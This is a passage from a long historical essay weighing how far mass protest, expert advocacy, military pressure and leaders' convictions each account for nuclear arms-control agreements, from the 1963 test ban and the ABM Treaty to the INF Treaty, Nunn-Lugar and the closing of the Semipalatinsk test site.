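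Economic strain explains why a Soviet leader would want to spend less on weapons, but not very well what Gorbachev did first. A pause in testing cannot have saved much money, the Oka missiles were new and expensive to destroy, and admitting American seismologists to Kazakhstan saved nothing. Zubok also dates the most serious budget pressures to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. He accepts that antinuclear movements influenced Gorbachev but considers the desire to reform the Soviet Union at least as important.

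Under Gorbachev but without Velikhov, the Soviet Union would probably still have sought arms cuts. It seems much less likely to have allowed foreign seismometers on its soil, and Gorbachev might have feared SDI for longer, perhaps until it was too late to reach an agreement with Reagan. The scientists have a good claim to credit for the seismic project, a reasonable claim for the length of the moratorium, and a smaller one for the decision that made the INF Treaty possible.

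Scientists continued to have some success after the Soviet system opened up, although Evangelista's theory would predict less. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had studied the uranium market, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted and sold 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads, earning roughly $17 billion. Neff's proposal needed no mass movement behind it, but by then both governments wanted to get rid of the warheads, and Moscow badly needed the money.

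## What the order of events can show

The timing seems to count against the view that protest led Reagan to disarm. The largest crowds marched between June 1982 and October 1983. In November 1984 Reagan carried 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, a Democrat who supported the freeze. He and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty three years later, when the marches had shrunk and Gallup had stopped asking about the freeze. If voters had forced Reagan to disarm, he should have conceded most during the marches and least after his re-election, but he did roughly the reverse.

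One reply is that Reagan won so easily because he had already softened his stance toward the Soviet Union. In the Boston Review, his strategist Richard Wirthlin recalls thinking in the summer of 1984 that Mondale was "within striking distance". On 24 September Reagan gave a speech at the United Nations that, by Shultz's account, contained no criticism of the Soviet Union. Four days later, after Mondale had attacked him for never meeting a Soviet leader, he received Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, at the White House. A candidate who adopts his opponent's best issue may win by a landslide even though voters care about it. But the economy was also recovering strongly, and Reagan would probably have won anyway.

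Another reply is that the movement's effects outlasted its marches. The Nation cites polls from 1986 in which 80% of Americans favoured a ban on underground tests and 84% favoured halving both arsenals. More than 80% approved of the INF Treaty, and their support helped it overcome opposition from figures such as Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger. Not all of this support can be attributed to the freeze campaign, since most Americans had wanted a halt to the arms race before the campaign became well known. The rise in support for eliminating nuclear weapons worldwide, from about a third in 1981 to four-fifths in 1983, is better evidence of its influence.

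The most convincing reply is that Reagan had offered the zero option in 1981, partly because of the European protests, and could not easily withdraw it when Gorbachev accepted. Pressure from 1981 could therefore affect a decision in 1987 even if the protests had ended. This explains why the United States agreed, but not why the Soviet Union did. A more general appeal to delayed effects is much weaker, because anything else that happened in 1983, including the arrival of the Pershing IIs, could also have taken four years to have an effect.

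### The speech of January 1984

Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985 can't explain everything either, because Reagan had softened his tone before then. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan began seeking better relations more than a year before Gorbachev took office. *Reagan's Plan*, a Hoover Institution review of her book, reports that she thinks the policy reversed completely within ten weeks. On 31 October 1983 Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, called the Soviet Union the greatest possible threat to American and world security. On 16 January 1984 Reagan spoke on television about the two countries' common interests, asked for a serious dialogue, and said that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms".

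Fischer's explanation is that Reagan had become afraid of an accidental nuclear war. The *Cold War Termination* entry in American Foreign Relations lists a television film and the shooting down of a Korean airliner among the events she considers decisive. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, with 269 people on board, after it strayed into Soviet airspace. In October Reagan saw *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on a town in Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

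From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and NATO fired nuclear weapons at Eastern European cities, then launched an all-out attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said his superiors had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. A week after it ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them.

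The events of early 1983 do not fit Fischer's account well, although the frightening autumn and conciliatory January that followed do. On 12 February 1983, Shultz and his wife had dinner with the Reagans. According to Shultz's account in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that evening, Reagan was keen to meet the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and tell him that "if Andropov is willing to do business, so am I". Yuri Andropov had become Soviet leader three months before. William Clark objected, but three days later Reagan met Dobrynin secretly for two hours. By June, Shultz and Dobrynin had met about ten times, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

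That spring the two governments also negotiated a grain agreement, and the Americans hoped that Gromyko would visit Washington. Shultz told colleagues in November that the attack on the airliner had "derailed these plans". It therefore interrupted the improvement in relations that Fischer thinks it helped to cause. Savranskaya's *Bringing Down the Walls* (2014) finds the same wish for contact in a handwritten letter to Leonid Brezhnev after the attempt on Reagan's life. She dates the letter to 1982, but the shooting took place in March 1981.

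Judging by the papers behind the speech, "reversal" also seems too strong a word. On 16 November Reagan told Shultz and McFarlane to form a small, secret group to review policy towards the Soviet Union. The group met three days later, and its minutes, in the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes*, don't mention Able Archer. But Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department warned that a troubled Soviet leadership could be dangerous, and wanted steps to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

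A policy paper for the meeting listed three goals that the administration should stop pursuing openly: military superiority, the collapse of the Soviet system, and challenging the system's legitimacy. The last answered a complaint Gromyko had made to the American ambassador in October. But the paper still called all three "desirable objectives", to be approached indirectly.

Reagan complained that the draft speech covered no new ground. Deaver and McFarlane agreed in a memo of 5 January 1984 (misdated 1983), held in the Reagan Library's *President Address* folder. They told him he had "said all this before" and that the aim was to show how his policies fitted together. The public tone changed a great deal that winter, but the policy changed less, and more gradually.

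### Was Able Archer a turning point?

Nate Jones, whose book HuffPost discusses in *Able Archer 83*, considers the exercise the most important event behind Reagan's change of approach. Historians disagree about whether it frightened anyone in Moscow. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and concluded that it did not.

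Much of the war-scare story depends on RYaN, a KGB programme to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Some Warsaw Pact forces went on alert during the exercise, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the NATO scenario turned nuclear. When the Politburo next met, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Miles traces most claims of a near-disaster to Gordievsky.

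Others think the danger was real. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* presents records as evidence that Soviet military leaders feared a first strike. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so Miles has relied heavily on its allies' files and on interviews.

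To explain Reagan's policy, though, we need to know what he believed by January 1984. The British passed on some of Gordievsky's reports at the time, but did so systematically only after he defected in 1985. In a 1988 statement quoted by War on the Rocks, McFarlane said that Reagan saw these reports as part of a Soviet "war-scare" campaign against the Euromissiles and SDI. Reagan's diary shows that he took Soviet fear seriously anyway. Able Archer may have added to his concern, but he had already been trying to open a dialogue for nine months.

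### The election

A simpler explanation for Reagan's peaceful speech in January 1984 is that he faced an election in November. At the breakfast meeting, Robert Gates of the CIA warned that any American initiative would look like election-year politics, and suggested using 1984 to prepare for a second term. Vice-President Bush said that the public was uneasy because it thought the two governments were not communicating. Deaver and McFarlane listed American opinion makers first among the speech's audiences, then West European governments and publics, and then Soviet leaders.

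Reagan was annoyed that television reporters treated the speech as politics. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes his diary, where he wrote that the speech was meant to counter Soviet propaganda about his sincerity, though that purpose was also political. The West German foreign minister danced for joy when he read the text, according to his aides. The official Soviet news agency dismissed the speech as propaganda.

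But Reagan could not have won votes by meeting Dobrynin in February 1983, because he kept the meeting from the press. He also remained interested in talks after he had won, and in March 1985, four months after the election, he wrote to invite Gorbachev to a summit. *The Second Cold War*, a 2021 study of foreign policy under Carter and Reagan, finds that Reagan's attitude changed before Able Archer and attributes the change to his own moderate views as well as the needs of his campaign. This seems right. Reagan probably wanted talks from early 1983 at the latest, and the approaching election helped persuade him to say so prominently. Protest deserves some credit for the speech, since the marches had helped create the unease that worried Bush, but it is harder to credit protest with Reagan's wish to negotiate.

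### Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons

Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons may be enough to explain that wish. Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan sincerely wanted to get rid of them. Arms Control Wonk (2009) considers this along with two other possible explanations, Able Archer and a shift of power among Reagan's advisers from hard-liners to deal-makers.

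Reagan's statements support Lettow. Even in the "evil empire" speech of March 1983, he called for the eventual "total elimination" of nuclear arsenals. That October he told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should see Andropov and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. In September 1984 he told Gromyko that he dreamed of a world without them. The October remark also shows how hard it is to separate conviction from politics, because the idea was Reagan's own but he tied acting on it to whether arms control remained an issue.

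In *Dreams for a Decade* (2023), Stephanie Freeman treats Reagan, Gorbachev and the activists as abolitionists who disagreed about methods, and argues that together they moved the superpowers from limiting their arsenals to reducing them. In Strategic Visions' *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman* (2024), she describes Reagan's December 1982 White House meeting with Helen Caldicott, a leading antinuclear campaigner. His daughter Patti had arranged it, and he later brought up Caldicott in National Security Council meetings on arms control.

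Freeman thinks the activists made Reagan feel he had to prove that his own strategy could produce cuts. This is a plausible way for protest to influence a president who thought the freeze was dangerous, but Reagan's references to Caldicott show only that he was paying attention. Freeman also argues that activists need allies in government, and that the movement of the 1980s was more influential than earlier ones because both leaders shared its goal. If so, the same marches might have achieved much less under other leaders.

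### What Reykjavik adds

At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Americans answered Gorbachev's package of cuts with a plan to eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years. Gorbachev then proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in the same period, and Reagan was willing. They failed to agree because of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program. Reagan promised to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines, and he did not believe the promise.

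The October 1986 summit is the best evidence that Reagan meant what he said about abolition. The freeze campaign's largest marches had taken place four years earlier, and a president who only wanted to calm the public could have offered far less. The Nation suggests that the Iran-Contra scandal later pushed Reagan closer to Gorbachev, but the scandal broke in November, too late to explain what he offered at the summit.

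Public opinion still mattered to Reagan. He asked Gorbachev to allow SDI testing as a favour, so that they could "go to the people as peacemakers". His chief of staff, Donald Regan, recalled that hesitating over the summit could have had "incalculable consequences in terms of world opinion". Reagan also kept building weapons. In a diary entry of 7 November, which appears in the notes to Keel's *Notes of a Meeting*, he described planning to modernise the nuclear arsenal while talking about eliminating it.

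Reagan blamed the lack of progress before Gorbachev on Soviet leaders who "keep dying on me", as he complained to his wife. Three of them did die between November 1982 and March 1985, but that does not fully excuse the lack of progress. Andropov told Bush and Shultz in November 1982 that he wanted an "active and businesslike dialogue", though he was too ill to appear in public after August 1983. Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader to share Reagan's goal and live long enough to negotiate.

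### Peace through strength

The best argument for peace through strength is that American weapons gave Moscow something to bargain for. When Reagan offered the zero option, NATO's missiles did not yet exist, and the Soviet Union had good reason to wait and see whether protesters would stop them without any Soviet concessions. Once the missiles had arrived, Moscow had something to gain from their removal. Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, called them a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple".

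Later events fit this argument. NATO kept installing its missiles after the Soviet walkout. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons, 1986*, Simons, an American diplomat, said the Soviets had "taken a pasting" in world opinion for leaving and had gained nothing by it. In January 1985, while Konstantin Chernenko was still Soviet leader, Gromyko agreed with Shultz to start new talks. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted roughly the terms it had rejected in 1981.

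SDI seems to have worked in a similar way at Reykjavik, where Gorbachev offered deep cuts in long-range weapons if Reagan would limit the program. Reagan's speechwriters had argued more generally in their January 1984 draft that the Soviets would compromise only if they got something in return, and that American strength allowed the United States to offer something.

However, the Soviet Union first responded to this strength by building up as well. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, an essay attacking the peace-through-strength view, reports that after NATO's deployment the Soviet Union left the talks, resumed deploying SS-20s, put shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and moved submarines closer to the American coast. In late 1984 the Soviet Union put a 45% increase in military spending into its next five-year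 plan. Vladimir Slipchenko, then on the Soviet General Staff, recalled that the armed forces had used the "evil empire" speech to justify intense preparations for war. Dobrynin thought that Reagan's hard line had strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted to copy it.

The essay also claims that Able Archer nearly caused a nuclear war, but Miles's evidence makes this very doubtful. The Nation disputes its picture of a Soviet build-up, arguing that Soviet military planning did not change much in the early 1980s. On either account, American pressure produced no important Soviet concession before 1985 except the return to talks. Defenders of the pressure can answer that it led the Politburo to choose Gorbachev. The dates are consistent with this, but according to the essay, no Soviet document or memoir supports the idea that American strength made the Soviet Union give way.

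Several of Gorbachev's colleagues have rejected the idea that American pressure worked. Alexander Yakovlev said that the American hard line "played no role. None." Georgy Arbatov called the idea "absolute nonsense", and Gorbachev himself called it "a very big delusion". Some writers cite the Soviet official Alexander Bessmertnykh as evidence that the pressure worked, though Wittner thinks his remarks at a 1993 conference were more nuanced. Dobrynin's view is harder to attribute to pride, because he credited Reagan with dropping his hostility, without which he thought Gorbachev could not have begun his reforms.

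The argument is therefore much stronger for the Euromissiles than for SDI. The United States traded away its Pershing IIs and cruise missiles in the INF Treaty but gave up nothing on SDI. Gorbachev got the treaty by dropping his demand for limits on SDI, which suggests that the programme delayed the treaty by several months.

### Where timing helps and where it doesn't

In the table, "fits" means an outcome came soon after a cause appeared or grew stronger. "Strains" means the outcome came too early, came long after the cause had weakened, or went against what the cause should have produced. "Undecided" means the dates are consistent with the explanation but don't favour it.

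| Outcome | Mass protest | Expert advocacy | Peace through strength | Leaders' convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer American language, 1982 and 1984 | Fits | Undecided | Strains in 1982, fits in 1984 | Undecided |
| Talks open, 1981–82 and 1985 | Fits in 1981–82, strains in 1985 | Undecided | Strains in 1981–82, fits in 1985 | Undecided |
| MX cut, 1983–85 | Fits | Undecided | Strains | Strains |
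| Soviet tests stop, 1985–87 | Undecided | Fits | Undecided | Fits |
| INF Treaty signed, 1987 | Strains | Undecided | Undecided | Fits |
| Missiles destroyed, from 1988 | Strains | Undecided | Undecided | Fits |

The last two rows match because the treaty required the destruction. The order of events mostly can't settle whether expert advocacy had an effect, because scientists had been meeting for decades, so few outcomes came soon after a change in what they were doing. The exception is the halt to Soviet tests, which began months after Yevgeny Velikhov gained a close adviser's access to Gorbachev, the new leader. But the halt also came five months after Gorbachev took power, so the dates can't separate Velikhov's influence from Gorbachev's own.

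The same problem affects the whole decade. Gorbachev took power too late to have caused the speech of January 1984, so dates can rule out some causes, but they can't rank the ones that were already present. By 1987 Western Europe had been through years of protest, NATO had missiles to trade, Soviet scientists had argued that SDI was not much of a threat, and both leaders wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

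The missiles and the marches may both have been necessary for the treaty. Suppose that Gorbachev would have refused it if NATO had no missiles to give up, and that Reagan would never have proposed the zero option without the European marches. Then there would have been no treaty without either one, and it would make no sense to assign 60% of the credit to one and 40% to the other. To test that possibility, historians would need a case in which governments faced similar choices with the missiles but without the marches, or the other way round.

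## Nuclear agreements with and without mass protest

No other agreement is similar enough to the INF Treaty to provide that test. But governments have limited nuclear weapons on other occasions since the 1950s, sometimes amid mass protest, sometimes on the advice of a few specialists, and sometimes with both. The comparison is rough, because the leaders, the weapons and relations between Washington and Moscow also differed.

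### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, yielded 15 megatons when the testers had expected 8. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of American weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. Its own studies were less reassuring, especially about strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that the body absorbs as if it were calcium.

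In St Louis, scientists and other residents collected children's baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) describe the survey as scientific research combined with a political movement against the arms race. The survey's results went to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago*. On 1 November 1961, women in 60 American cities joined a one-day strike against nuclear testing. The network they formed, Women Strike for Peace, campaigned under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison". Robinson (2021), in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, gives the usual estimate of 50,000 strikers but notes that the movement's historian could not verify it.

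Officials had been worrying about their reputation for years by then. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," President Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954. Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Dulles feared losing allies, mainly Japan, West Germany and Britain.

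The scientists who knew most about nuclear testing disagreed over whether anyone could verify a test ban. In March 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify one, though small underground explosions would be hard to detect. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests a few days later. That summer experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could identify 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that a country could muffle its explosions to hide them, but a scientist at the rival Los Alamos laboratory disagreed with him.

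A mistake then helped Teller's side. In December 1958 an Air Force office reported that new data made underground tests look much harder to tell from earthquakes. The office had overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators correctly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error. By then the negotiators had spent years on verification.

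Both governments stuck to the halt for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The talks continued, and the argument about a permanent ban narrowed to the number of inspections. American negotiators started at 20 a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five. The Soviets would accept two or three. Kennedy was therefore willing to consider the compromise that Randall Forsberg wondered about in Stockholm, but Khrushchev would not raise his offer. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

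In 1963, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The final talks took only 12 days because atmospheric explosions could be detected without inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a similar agreement in January 1959 because he wanted to continue testing, but Dulles rejected it as bad public relations.

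The protesters helped get the three governments to stop testing in the atmosphere, but the weapons laboratories could keep testing underground. A later official American study linked fallout to perhaps 11,000 deaths in the United States, which suggests how much ending the atmospheric tests mattered. But as Meyer points out in *How to Save the World*, the number of tests rose after 1963, and underground testing became routine. The protest movement had grown out of fear for children's health, and it lost much of its urgency once fallout was less of a danger to their milk. Women Strike for Peace turned to the Vietnam War.

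Wiesner later said the credit for persuading Kennedy belonged to Women Strike for Peace, the disarmament group SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, "not to the arms controllers inside government". This is strong testimony, because Wiesner was one of those arms controllers. But the remark appeared in Science in March 1970, when he was opposing a new weapon and needed the public's help. Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning scientist who campaigned in public, also counts as both an expert and a protester. And Kennedy had his own reasons for wanting a treaty. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a treaty would isolate China, which was close to its first test.

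Protest seems to have had its largest effect at the beginning, when it made testing the subject of the talks, and at the end. Burr and Montford think years of campaigning helped build the wide public support the treaty had when the Senate approved it 80 to 19. In between, the specialists and the two leaders decided what the treaty would cover.

### Missile defence and the suburbs

For about ten years after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, scientific advisers persuaded US presidents not to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would use interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. They told Eisenhower and Kennedy that the technology was inadequate. In 1967 Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, brought all the former White House science advisers and the past and present heads of Pentagon research to meet President Johnson. Everyone but the current research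 head advised against deployment, but Johnson "was not impressed", according to *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974).

Johnson was more worried about the Republicans. On 14 September Richard Nixon threatened to make missile defence an election issue, and four days later McNamara announced a "light" system called Sentinel, which Primack and von Hippel call "a Republican-oriented system". McNamara said it would protect the country from China. He cited the scientists' unanimous advice against a heavy system designed to stop a Soviet attack, but did not mention that nearly all of them had opposed the light one too.

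Bethe, Wiesner and Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, lost the argument inside the government and took it to Congress and the public. The Army soon won them allies when it made test borings late in 1968 at five possible sites around Chicago, one of them inside the village of Westchester. Selk (1969) reports in *Sentinel in the Backyard* that a physicist at the nearby Argonne National Laboratory noticed and tipped off the press. At a congressional hearing, Sidney Yates, a congressman from Chicago, described protests there and in Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. Marchers shouted "No bombs in the backyard!", according to Time's *Shelving the Safeguard*.

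The residents and the physicists had somewhat different objections. People in the suburbs disliked living beside nuclear warheads. Time's *The ABM* reported that the Argonne physicist David Inglis warned that an interceptor might explode in the ground by accident, but that Bethe was untroubled by that risk. Bethe and his colleagues argued that even Chinese missiles could get past the defence, and that building it would start another arms race. They increasingly stressed the first point, hoping it would win over members of Congress who had no interest in disarmament.

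In March 1969, President Nixon responded to the residents by moving the missiles away from the cities, and he renamed the system Safeguard. The move did not address the physicists' objections, which they pressed in hearings before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. When the committee's chairman, William Fulbright, asked for independent scientists who thought the system would work, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supplied eight names. Four were invited and three testified, but none tried to rebut the technical criticisms. They supported Safeguard chiefly as a first step toward a larger defense, which Nixon had said he did not want.

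On 6 August 1969 the Senate rejected an amendment to bar deployment by 51 votes to 49, according to the roll-call database Voteview. A related amendment failed that day on a tie. In *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, Doty (1972) considered the debate the most intense and bitter that any weapon had yet caused. Nixon won the vote but never got the 12 sites he wanted.

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. A later agreement reduced the limit to one site each. The United States could have used its second site to defend Washington, but the administration gave up the idea in the face of congressional and popular opposition, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

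Supporters of Safeguard could dispute the claim that its opponents brought about the treaty. They had argued in 1969 that the United States needed a system under construction to have something to trade, and the Soviet Union did sign after the Senate had approved one. This peace-through-strength argument may be partly right. But Congress would probably never have let Nixon build the full system, so opposition from suburban residents and physicists had reduced what he gave up by signing. Similarly, George Shultz thought the trouble over the MX missile was a reason to press ahead with START.

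*The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 essay, argues that the treaty also succeeded because it appealed at once to people who wanted disarmament, a stable balance or an American advantage. Many of the scientists wanted a stable balance. They opposed missile defence because they wanted each side to remain vulnerable to retaliation, an aim few marchers would have used as a slogan. Meyer counts the treaty as a win for the activists but "not one that peace activists could easily brag about".

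### Nunn-Lugar

In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, and nobody in Washington knew who would control the roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had met Gorbachev in Moscow after the failed coup that August and come home worried. He and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, proposed taking $1 billion from the defence budget to help the Soviet Union. They had to withdraw the plan in mid-November because voters in a recession did not want to send money to a former enemy.

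The idea survived because a small group of specialists had already studied the problem. Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, and three colleagues had just finished a study of what might happen to the weapons if the country broke up. Carter presented it to Nunn and a Republican senator, Richard Lugar, at a meeting that also included William Perry, a former Pentagon official, and David Hamburg, who ran the Carnegie foundation that had paid for much of the work. Nunn and Lugar made the case to other senators over breakfast two days later. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons.

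No mass protest had called for this programme, and the Bush administration was lukewarm about it, yet it achieved the strongest of the five kinds of restraint. American money and equipment helped to remove every nuclear warhead from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus by the end of 1996. By 2013, when the original arrangement with Russia ended, the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 long-range warheads and destroy hundreds of missiles, along with silos, bombers and submarines. Another expert's proposal from the same months, Thomas Neff's scheme for turning surplus warhead uranium into reactor fuel, also went ahead without a mass movement. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, the interviewer suggests that it might never have happened without the scientists' earlier work.

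Nunn and Lugar's success does not show that experts do better when protesters stay out of the way, because their problem was unusually favourable. They were asking their own government for a sum that was tiny compared with the defence budget. The weapons belonged to someone else, no American weapons programme stood to lose, and the new Russian government wanted the help. Public attention might even have done harm, given what had happened to the first proposal. There was also less to negotiate, because the START treaty had already settled many of the cuts. The programme was good at carrying out restraint that governments had already accepted, which is a different task from persuading them to accept it.

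### Closing the site at Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at a site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, which American seismologists had monitored from nearby in 1986. Local people had lived with fallout from the early tests, and officials had kept silent about it. In February 1989 an underground test leaked radioactive gas. Olzhas Suleimenov, a well-known Kazakh poet running for the new Soviet parliament, had a slot on live television to read his poems. He used it to denounce the leak and call on viewers to meet three days later at the Writers' Union in Alma-Ata, the Kazakh capital.

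About 5,000 people came and founded a movement, which they named Nevada-Semipalatinsk after the American and Soviet test sites. More than a million people signed its petition, and miners threatened to strike. Local doctors testified to illness around the site, and in 1990 the movement and the physicians' group IPPNW held an international congress in Alma-Ata. By most accounts the Soviet government had planned 18 tests for 1989, but it carried out seven. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk was that October. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site by decree on 29 August 1991, a week after the coup in Moscow collapsed and 42 years to the day after the first Soviet test there.

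This grassroots movement stopped a weapons programme at one site within months, but circumstances helped enormously. Gorbachev had allowed freer speech and contested elections, and he disliked testing anyway. The generals also had another site, Novaya Zemlya, where they held one more test in October 1990. The cause also gave Nazarbayev and other Kazakh politicians a way to assert control over their own territory, and the decree was much easier to issue because the central government had just lost most of its authority. The protest probably slowed testing in 1989, but the closure was final because Soviet power collapsed.

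The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research group sceptical of disarmament campaigns, argues that such campaigns are much more likely to influence democracies than dictatorships. The Semipalatinsk case supports this, since Soviet citizens had never stopped a nuclear test while the state was closed but did so almost as soon as it began to open. But the case also runs against Matthew Evangelista's observation that Soviet disarmament campaigners lost influence after 1989. He was referring to people like Yevgeny Velikhov, who relied on access to one leader, whereas Suleimenov could appeal to voters. Opening the political system seems to have weakened influence through personal access and made influence through voters possible.

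American campaigners used the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing as an example. Writing for the Kroc Institute, Cortright credits a long campaign, begun by the group American Peace Test, with the 1992 law that cut off money for tests. The law was a compromise that stopped testing for nine months, then allowed a few more tests before a permanent halt in 1996. President Bush opposed the halt but signed the bill a month before an election. The bill also contained money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The Soviet moratorium had removed the best argument for continuing to test, and there was no mass march that year that could explain the law's timing.

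### Experts who wanted more weapons

Specialists had argued both for and against the test ban, and in the late 1970s those who distrusted arms control won the argument. Paul Nitze, who later took the "walk in the woods" with his Soviet counterpart, had been organising support for weapons for decades. In 1969 he helped run a committee that supported Safeguard, and one of its young researchers was Richard Perle. In November 1976, days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency, Nitze, Eugene Rostow and other former officials and academics launched the Committee on the Present Danger. They believed the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States and that most Americans had not noticed.

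The committee's main target was SALT II. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, explains that Nitze feared a Soviet first strike aimed at American missiles. He did not claim that the treaty's numbers were absurd, but he thought a modest deal that left this danger in place would reduce support for new weapons and lead to worse deals later. Carter, by contrast, expected a treaty to make Congress more willing to pay for modernisation. Both men presented their forecasts about American politics as strategy.

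The committee never had more than a few hundred members, and it relied on pamphlets, testimony, briefings and personal contacts, the usual methods of expert advocacy. No mass movement campaigned for SALT II, and peace groups cared little for a treaty that allowed both countries to keep building weapons. Carter signed it in June 1979, but he had lost much of the argument before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. Platt (1982), in *The politics of arms control and the strategic balance*, blames much of this on how Carter's administration handled the politics of the talks between 1977 and 1979.

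Reagan had joined the committee, and as president he gave dozens of its members government posts. Rostow became head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Wittner, Rostow called the experience of the SALT treaties "painful and unsatisfactory" and said that his first task was to reassess what such agreements were for. The group therefore had the kind of access that Emanuel Adler describes in his account of how experts brought about the ABM Treaty, and used it to delay new talks. Adler's theory of how specialists gain influence applies equally to specialists who want more missiles.

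This also complicates any claim that "the experts" produced arms control. Bethe and Teller were both physicists with first-hand knowledge of nuclear weapons, so a senator could not settle their disagreement about verifying a test ban by checking credentials. Politicians chose the experts they wanted to hear. Eisenhower wanted a halt to testing in 1958 and listened to Bethe, while Reagan wanted a build-up first in 1981 and appointed Rostow. Protest sometimes changed what politicians wanted to hear, and that may be how it helped Bethe's side most.

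### Other treaties, and the end of New START

Four more agreements extend the comparison.

| Agreement | Mass protest | Expert pressure | Leaders' position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Little aimed at this treaty; Vietnam dominated protest | Strong, mostly inside governments | Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer nuclear states | In force since 1970; the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons |
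| SALT II, 1979 | Little on either side | Strong and divided | Carter and Brezhnev in favour; many senators opposed | Signed but never ratified; both sides mostly kept to it until 1986 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Years of campaigning, then worldwide protest at French tests in 1995 | Strong, especially on verification; weapons laboratories had doubts | Clinton in favour; the Senate rejected it in 1999 | Signed but never in force |
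| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Many campaign groups, few large crowds | Strong on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war | Many non-nuclear states in favour; every nuclear-armed state opposed | In force since 2021 without any nuclear-armed state |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest success without a mass movement of its own. It required most countries to forgo nuclear weapons they did not have, and both superpowers stood to gain. The test-ban protests may have helped indirectly. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* show that from the 1950s to the Carter years, American officials connected a full test ban with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They had learned to take the subject seriously while protesters were demanding a ban for other reasons.

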